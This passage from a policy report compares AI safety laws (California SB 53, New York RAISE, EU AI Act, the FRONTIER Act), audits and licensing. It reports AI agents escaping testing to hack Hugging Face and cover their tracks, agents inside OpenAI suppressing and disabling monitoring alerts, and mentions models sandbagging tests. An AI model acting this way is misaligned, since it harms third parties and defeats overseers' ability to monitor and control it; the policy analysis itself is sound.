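1. It publishes a safety framework and follows it. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators. It also covers the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the risk that a model will get round oversight there.
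2. During the spring, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The normal interval is three months, but the company can set another reasonable schedule.
3. By the day of release, it publishes a report on the model. This covers the intended uses, any restrictions, the results of the risk assessments in summary, and how far outside evaluators took part.
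4. If a critical safety incident occurs, it reports the incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. The act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

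A frontier developer with less revenue needs no framework, but it must still publish a basic report with each model and report incidents. The act's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident faces no penalty under the act.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident excludes many near misses. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act did not cover the breach and that its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, considers that a mistake.

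A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring can be a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face agents arguably met this definition, since they tried to cover their tracks and the test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A discovery that OpenAI reported in early October may fit better. Agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

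The public cannot easily find out whether a company has filed a report, because the act exempts these reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, but these will leave out any near miss that falls outside the act's definition of a reportable incident.

In August, OpenAI itself asked California to go further by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which also calls for stronger protection against models getting round a developer's internal controls. The monitoring requirement closely matches the Hugging Face breach, but it would not necessarily cover a model that escaped and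 did something else.

### New York and the European Union compared

Other legislatures have borrowed from SB 53, so its gaps matter outside California. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state's choices in implementing the act will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and its voluntary Code of Practice describes a way to meet them.

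| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who can read the safety plan | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
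| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |

CSIS found that New York's RAISE Act was one of only two frameworks in its comparison without whistleblower protection. The act's shorter deadline for reporting incidents would give officials more time to warn other companies about an attack in progress, but the first report would probably contain more guesswork because a company may need weeks to work out what its agents did.

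The Code of Practice gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A breach like the one at Hugging Face fits the European rules better than it fits SB 53, because the cybersecurity category doesn't require an injury. It is less clear how the deadline applies to a model not yet on the European market.

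The EU also relies less on public scrutiny. A developer can give the AI Office details that it would redact from a published plan, and since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents and impose fines. This should produce franker reports, but customers, investors and outside researchers have to trust the office to review them properly.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November 2026. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

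Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict controls and constant oversight while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He claims that in the weeks before the breach, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

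OpenAI disputes these allegations. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company published after the breach, and to its stronger safeguards.

According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the state's account of what the company said, and the incidents may range from trivial to serious. The number is still important because the public had not learned it from any report under SB 53. It emerged from an investigation in which Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

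Bonta complains that OpenAI answered the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's account is right, a large company can withhold detail even from an official with legal power to demand it, so it could easily keep a routine quarterly summary vague.

The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework or hides an incident. This suit asks a judge to make OpenAI improve its monitoring, use secure test environments and give up profits from the practices. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be about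 $200,000. It could be much higher if the court also counted misleading statements, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably still matter more than the penalty.

Published statements matter in this case even without SB 53, because Bonta compares OpenAI's assurances with what its agents did. He would have had less basis for a case against a company that had promised less.

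### Weak plans, redactions and small fines

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard for that approach. Because the act penalises developers for breaking their own promises, it gives them a reason to keep those promises vague. A company that promises to stop internal use of any model that passes a certain test for hacking ability breaks the law if it keeps using such a model. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" complies once its managers have considered them, even if they take none.

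A company can also change its plan without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company's framework under SB 53 included a promise to stop training like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, the company could drop it too. The public would at least learn of the change and could judge the reasons.

Redactions are harder for outsiders to judge. A developer may remove whatever it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some redaction is sensible, since a full account of how a model fails could help an attacker. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, where it can do so safely, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the developer makes the first decision about what to remove, and the test results that would embarrass it may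 well be the same ones that would help an attacker.

The fines are small relative to the largest developers' revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, or about $1 million every eight minutes. SB 53 has no daily fine, but even if a court counted every day of a year-long breach as a separate violation, at $1 million each, the total of $365 million would be about 0.6% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be almost $2 billion.

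Precautions can cost far more than $1 million. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the breach added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so a company that cared only about the fine might pay it rather than add such monitoring. A breach could also damage a company's reputation, drive away customers and, if proven, count against it in a later lawsuit. These consequences probably deter a large developer more than the fine does, but they depend on somebody discovering the breach.

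### Employees who speak up

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a published plan doesn't match what happens inside the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

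SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A salesperson who happened to find evidence of a hidden incident would not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect them for reporting that the company had broken SB 53.

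The act protects an employee's report only if it goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside safety groups. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors each quarter. A director accused in a report does not receive it.

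In October 2026, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said that OpenAI had fired them on pretexts. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined the breach with Redwood Research. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

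Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said the company fired her over access to an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that safety concerns had anything to do with the firings, and the public accounts don't show who is right. The company told NPR that the three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In the company's statement, its research leaders agreed that it must remain possible to monitor models and promised to bring in outside assessors (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers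 after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

Korbak's account illustrates how SB 53 would work in court. His job probably made him a covered employee. Talking to METR would not be protected, since METR is not on the law's list of recipients. Warnings to his managers might be protected if he reasonably believed that the loss of monitoring created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. He would have to show that those warnings more likely than not contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for a legitimate reason. That standard could be hard to meet for a company that had put nothing in writing, though a proven breach of confidentiality rules might be enough.

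Even if OpenAI acted properly, the firings may discourage other employees from speaking to outsiders. When an employee asks for a temporary order against a company, the act requires the judge to consider the chilling effect on colleagues.

OpenAI had faced similar complaints before. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (2024) describes reports that the company fired two safety researchers for allegedly leaking information. Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he gave up his equity so he could criticise the company later. SB 53 now bans contracts that stop covered employees from going to the attorney general, but it doesn't protect public criticism. Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower rules for AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in a US House committee since May 2025.

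### Whether federal rules should replace state laws

Supporters of a single national rule want to spare companies from having different duties in each state. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. Congress had already considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation.

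As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would probably prevent California from widening its definition of an incident. But the bill's definition includes loss of control even when no one is injured, so federal law would be stricter than SB 53 on this point.

Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to pass no AI rules while telling states not to pass any either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). His objection would be weaker if Congress passed a strong law. But states could still respond faster if that law turned out to have a gap, as SB 53 did within seven months of taking effect.

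Complying with several disclosure laws also seems manageable. They apply to a handful of rich companies, and a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's normal deadline and California's. Differences in definitions are more troublesome, because lawyers must check each event against every law. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing California to accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, if the federal rules are at least as strict. It also overrides newer city and county rules on the same subject, so its drafters evidently saw some value in uniformity.

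In Congress, opinion has moved towards a federal minimum. Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in force. It would also require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan's Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted the changes and that she may go ahead without him.

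Two Democrats and a Republican published the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November and were still seeking advice on the wording. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to act against dangerous models. One sponsor calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that would also set a federal minimum.

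The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, which makes a federal minimum more likely than full preemption. They will still need Republican votes, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

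## Independent audits

A published safety plan does little good if nobody outside the company can check whether the company follows it. An independent auditor can read unpublished records, question staff and test models, and then report what it finds. The value of that report depends on which of these questions the auditor had to answer:

- Did the company follow its own plan?
- Is the plan adequate?
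- Is this particular model safe enough to use or release?

Suppose a developer promises that, before its staff use a new model widely, it will spend two days testing whether the model will help with biological weapons. An auditor checking compliance confirms from the logs that the tests took two days and passes the company. An auditor judging the plan would ask whether two days are enough. An auditor judging the model would run its own tests, and might get dangerous instructions out of it after a week of careful prompting. Compliance is the easiest of the three to judge, because the company has already written the standard the auditor applies.

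### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for such audits. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
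|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective use of favourable test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
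| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model; constant monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

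Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 perhaps during 2027 with heavy investment in the methods.

They stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain, but even large errors would hardly matter to a developer with revenue like Anthropic's. The harder problems are finding qualified people, giving them safe access to secrets, and inventing tests that work.

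An AAL-1 audit focuses on one system, so it can describe that system accurately and still mislead people about the company. A developer keeps many models, including research versions with fewer safeguards than its public product. It may change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. It may also protect its model weights badly even if it protects its customer service well. Even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would have missed the danger behind the Hugging Face breach, which came from an unreleased model.

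### What evaluators can see

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer, who can send a model questions and read its answers. Some tested models before release, but rarely for more than a few weeks. Evaluators seldom saw any training data or the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Some faced tight limits on the number of questions, and companies sometimes changed the model during a test.

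With this kind of access, an evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it. Failing to find the ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because someone with more time or better prompts might succeed. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. Access to the model's written reasoning and internal workings would make sandbagging easier to detect, but detection still wouldn't be certain.

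A few evaluators have had better access. METR read the unredacted version of one company's safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. This is a good partial check on a developer's power to decide what the public may read. Later in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring that they could not have found from outside. But OpenAI chose to give them access, and an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access to its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

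### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators.

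Law firms disagree about what the Illinois auditor has to examine. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an audit of "model risks and mitigations". But DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with the act's section on safety frameworks, which suggests that the auditor checks whether the company followed its plan and need not judge the plan itself. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the test is whether the developer "substantially complied", so an auditor could probably overlook small lapses.

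The audit still has some force. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the act as requiring frameworks to address the risks of internal use, so the auditor can ask about models that no customer has seen. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must also give the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

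As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm that other people caused with their models. This could attract companies that fear being sued, but companies that see little risk of lawsuits could stay out.

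AB 1405, a California bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have auditors enrol with a state agency, and the public could report auditors' misconduct to that agency. The bill would not require any developer to commission an audit. Illinois does require audits, but it leaves each developer to find a competent auditor. A register like the one AB 1405 proposes would therefore be more useful alongside an audit requirement like the one in Illinois.

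### How the FRONTIER Act would assess the largest developers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. For very large developers, it adds a separate assessment by an independent verification organisation, here called an assessor. The process runs as follows:

1. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses the assessor. To get a licence, it must prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan that covers its tests, methods and staff.
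2. The developer hires a licensed assessor and gives it timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer can set reasonable security rules, but the assessor must report any serious limit on what it could see.
3. At least every six months, the assessor sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The report covers internal use as well as released models, lists any failures and recommends corrections.
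4. The developer has 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
5. The assessor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the assessor decides at any point that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then consider an emergency order. If new information, such as evidence of a dangerous new ability, overturns an earlier favourable finding, the assessor must send a supplemental report within seven days rather than wait for the next six-monthly report.

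The assessor cannot force the company to follow recommendations. The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million a day for denying access, failing to reply or misleading the government, but none for rejecting a recommendation. A developer could reply on time, promise very little, receive an unfavourable opinion and carry on, unless the danger was imminent. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which could partly fix this. Even without such rules, officials would have a signed warning from an expert, which they rarely have now.

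The assessor's standard is also looser than it sounds. The bill treats safeguards as "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. In the earlier example, a release with a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster has an expected harm of $50 billion. The assessor could approve the model if it expected $80 billion of public benefits, but would have to object if it expected only $40 billion. Nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well, so two honest assessors could easily disagree.

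The assessments would also start late. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers have up to a year to hire an assessor after the first one with room for a client is licensed. Even if that licence were issued on the day the rules were due, the first developer might not have to hire an assessor until about 18 months after the bill became law. If nobody qualified for a licence, the requirement would never take effect.

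### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to please the company that hires it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the Illinois law tries to limit this incentive by banning any financial interest between the two except the fee, which cannot depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its compliance audits. But the company still chooses the auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the next year.

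Financial auditing shows the danger of having companies pay their own auditors. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it audited Enron honestly. Congress tightened the rules after Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, but companies remained their auditors' clients.

The best evidence that a different arrangement works comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. The state already required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system, which changed the auditors' position in four ways:

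- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so no plant could choose its own.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Technicians measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, an implausible number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), whereas the technicians found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

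This is strong evidence that auditors lie less when the company they audit cannot choose, pay or dismiss them. It doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all at once.

AI auditors have even more reason to fear losing a client than those in Gujarat, because there are so few clients. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that divided its work equally among five AI companies would get 20% from each. Random assignment and a central fund would help, and neither needs hundreds of companies. A regulator could rotate three or four auditors among five developers and pay them from a levy on all five.

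The re-measurements would be harder to copy in AI audits. Two technicians who test the same chimney should get similar readings, which they can compare with a legal limit. But AI evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model can help build a weapon, because one is better at prompting it than another. A second auditor could more reliably check whether a test took place, which version of the model the company tested, and who approved the result. So the lesson from Gujarat applies best to compliance audits, and much less to judgements about whether a plan or a model is safe enough.

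The FRONTIER Act includes something like the re-measurements, since the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. But both the Act and the White House Accord let developers choose their assessor. Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay auditors, including a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and payment by insurers. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Gujarat result is a fairly good reason to try a central fund first.

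### Whether victims should be able to sue the assessor

The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed assessor immune from all claims for losses arising from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except claims of wilful misconduct brought by or on behalf of people who were killed or seriously injured. Those claimants would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and their claims would automatically fail if the assessor had acted consistently with its duties and the regulations.

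This completely protects careless assessors from liability. Suppose an assessor skipped half its tests because it was short of staff, and the model then helped someone release a virus. The victims would probably lose in court unless they could show that the assessor had skipped the tests deliberately and wrongfully. If a cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of property and injured nobody, the owners could not sue the assessor, even if it had lied.

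The case for liability is that it would make an assessor pay for careless work. Victims can sue without an official's permission, and a lawsuit can bring out internal documents that a regulator never asked for. The immunity removes most of this pressure on assessors to be careful.

Supporters of immunity can reply that few assessors would take the work without it. If an assessor earns $1 million from an audit and faces a one in a thousand chance of a $1 billion judgment, the expected cost equals the fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent opinion would be most valuable. And since a small firm can lose no more than it owns, the threat of a judgment larger than its assets would not make it much more careful.

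In place of lawsuits, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. An assessor can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, but the developer failed to act. This gives assessors a good reason to report problems in writing. But the penalty depends on an official being willing to act, and revoking a licence does not help the victims. The bill also forbids assessors from knowingly misstating facts in a report, but sets no fine for doing so.

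The bill's immunity applies only if a catastrophe has happened, so it leaves out one of the lawsuits that auditors have most reason to fear. A developer might sue over a critical report that drove away customers or lowered its share price, even if the report was accurate. The immunity protects auditors much less from such a client than from people their mistakes might hurt.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a limited safe harbour that would protect only auditors who acted in good faith and followed recognised good practice. They also want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for a harm. This seems better than the bill's near-total immunity, but courts would need to know what good practice is, and the field has not yet agreed on it. Lawmakers could also cap the damages an assessor owes at some multiple of its fee, which would keep some penalty for careless work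 without making the job uninsurable.

### Private or government assessors

The main arguments for private assessors are speed, skill and competition. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards and yearly audits. A developer could choose which body to join, and joining would protect it from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball expects the bodies to compete on cost and to invent better methods, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

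Ball draws on *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies must choose a private regulator but can switch, and they compare regulators on cost and efficiency. This should discourage pointless paperwork. It also gives companies a reason to look for the most lenient regulator, since one that asks fewer questions will usually be cheaper and quicker.

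Ball answers that if a private body negligently overlooks one company's failures, the commission can revoke its licence, and every company it certified then loses its protection from lawsuits. A careful company would therefore avoid a body known to be lax. Ball accepts that this is a crude penalty. With so few frontier developers, the commission might have to remove protection from half the industry because of one company's mistake, and it might well decide not to. The careful company would also have to know how strictly the body treated other companies, and that information is mostly confidential.

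Government assessors don't need to win clients, and they can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have found problems that developers fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to match private salaries and keep up with new models, and that leaving most audits to private firms avoids giving one institution too much power over AI.

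Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, at non-profits and government institutes combined. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, had about 15 to 20. The British institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. At least one government has therefore recruited more of these specialists than either of the best-known private evaluators, though the staffing figures don't clearly favour government or private evaluators overall.

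Full audits would quickly use up this supply. If five developers each needed 20 specialists all year, that would take 100 people, perhaps a third of the field, without counting anyone to check the auditors' work or examine smaller companies. Ordinary security auditors, who belong to a large and well-established profession, could take on some tasks, such as testing whether a stranger can get into the building or the network, but very few of them know how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

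## Licences and government approval before release

Under a licensing law, an AI developer would need government approval before going ahead. By contrast, a developer can usually carry on after an auditor tells it that its safeguards are poor. Governments already license banks, nuclear reactors and medicines. In AI, they could license a company, a single training run or the release of a finished model.

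| | Company licence | Training licence | Release approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Before the company does any frontier work | Before each run above a compute threshold | After training, before customers get the model |
| Evidence | Security, staff, finances, past incidents | Planned computing, results from smaller models, protection of the weights | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards |
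| What the developer must prove | It is competent to do the work | It can contain whatever the run produces | The risk is acceptable |
| Decision | Grant or refuse for a fixed term | Allow the run, shrink it or refuse | Approve for everyone, for some customers or for nobody |
| Conditions | Inspections, incident reports | Pauses for tests, isolation from the internet | Misuse filters, monitoring, a staged launch |
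| Revocation | All covered work stops | The run stops and the company secures the weights | The company withdraws the model, but cannot recall published weights |

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a model is safe. If officials cannot tell whether a model would help a novice make a virus, it stays unreleased if the developer must show that it is safe, but goes on sale if the government must show that it is dangerous. A time limit can also shift the burden. Until 1962, an American drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

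Officials have the least information when they license a training run, because the model doesn't exist yet. Developers can forecast a larger model's average performance fairly well, but not which abilities it will have. A training licence would therefore have to focus on containment. It could have covered the Hugging Face breach if its conditions had extended to how OpenAI tested the model after training.

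Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed something closer to a company licence in September 2023. An independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models if they maintained programmes for managing risk, testing before release and reporting incidents. Such a licence covers everything a company does. But revoking it would cut off every customer at once, so officials might hesitate to do it for anything short of a disaster.

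### The argument for licences and two objections

The best-known case for considering licences is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues. They argue that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that models can spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication. Punishing a company after the harm might then be too late. They want government to help set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and give a regulator power to enforce the standards. They would reserve licences, the most demanding form of enforcement they discuss, for the riskiest activities.

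In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024) doubted that licensing was feasible. A regulator needs a criterion to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones, but researchers had not agreed on one. It also needs staff who can apply the criterion, and the government had few.

Testing has improved since then, and government testers can sometimes show that a model is dangerous. But most licences would require a developer to prove that its model is safe, which no test can do. The technical objection therefore still applies to those licences, but it is much weaker against a licence that lets officials stop a release when they find a specific danger.

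Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, made a different objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that more people can build a model with any given ability as training gets cheaper, and that criminals won't apply for a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather protect the targets, for example by making software harder to hack. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they added that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A phishing email may look like ordinary business correspondence, and the harm comes from how someone uses it.

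They were right that existing abilities get cheaper, but only a few companies can afford to build a new frontier model. While that remains true, a licence can delay the spread of a new ability even if it cannot prevent it. The delay may be useful because it gives software makers a head start on repairing flaws that a new model can find. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Officials can require a head start without deciding whether the model is safe.

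### Evidence from drugs and nuclear power

Thalidomide is the standard example of harm that drug approval prevented. The sedative caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for more data, and the drug never went on sale. The FDA counted 17 affected American births, in which the mothers had taken samples handed out by doctors or pills bought abroad.

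Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that drugs are effective as well as safe. Peltzman (1973) found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He estimated that the law cost patients the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, though less steeply, so the American law probably caused only part of the drop in the United States.

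In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster approval gained patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe was 56,000 years. This suggests that an understaffed regulator can do a lot of harm just by delaying approvals.

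The deadlines seem to have harmed drug safety. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. The figure is imprecise because there were few withdrawals, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. Still, an AI reviewer with 30 days to examine a model would face similar pressure.

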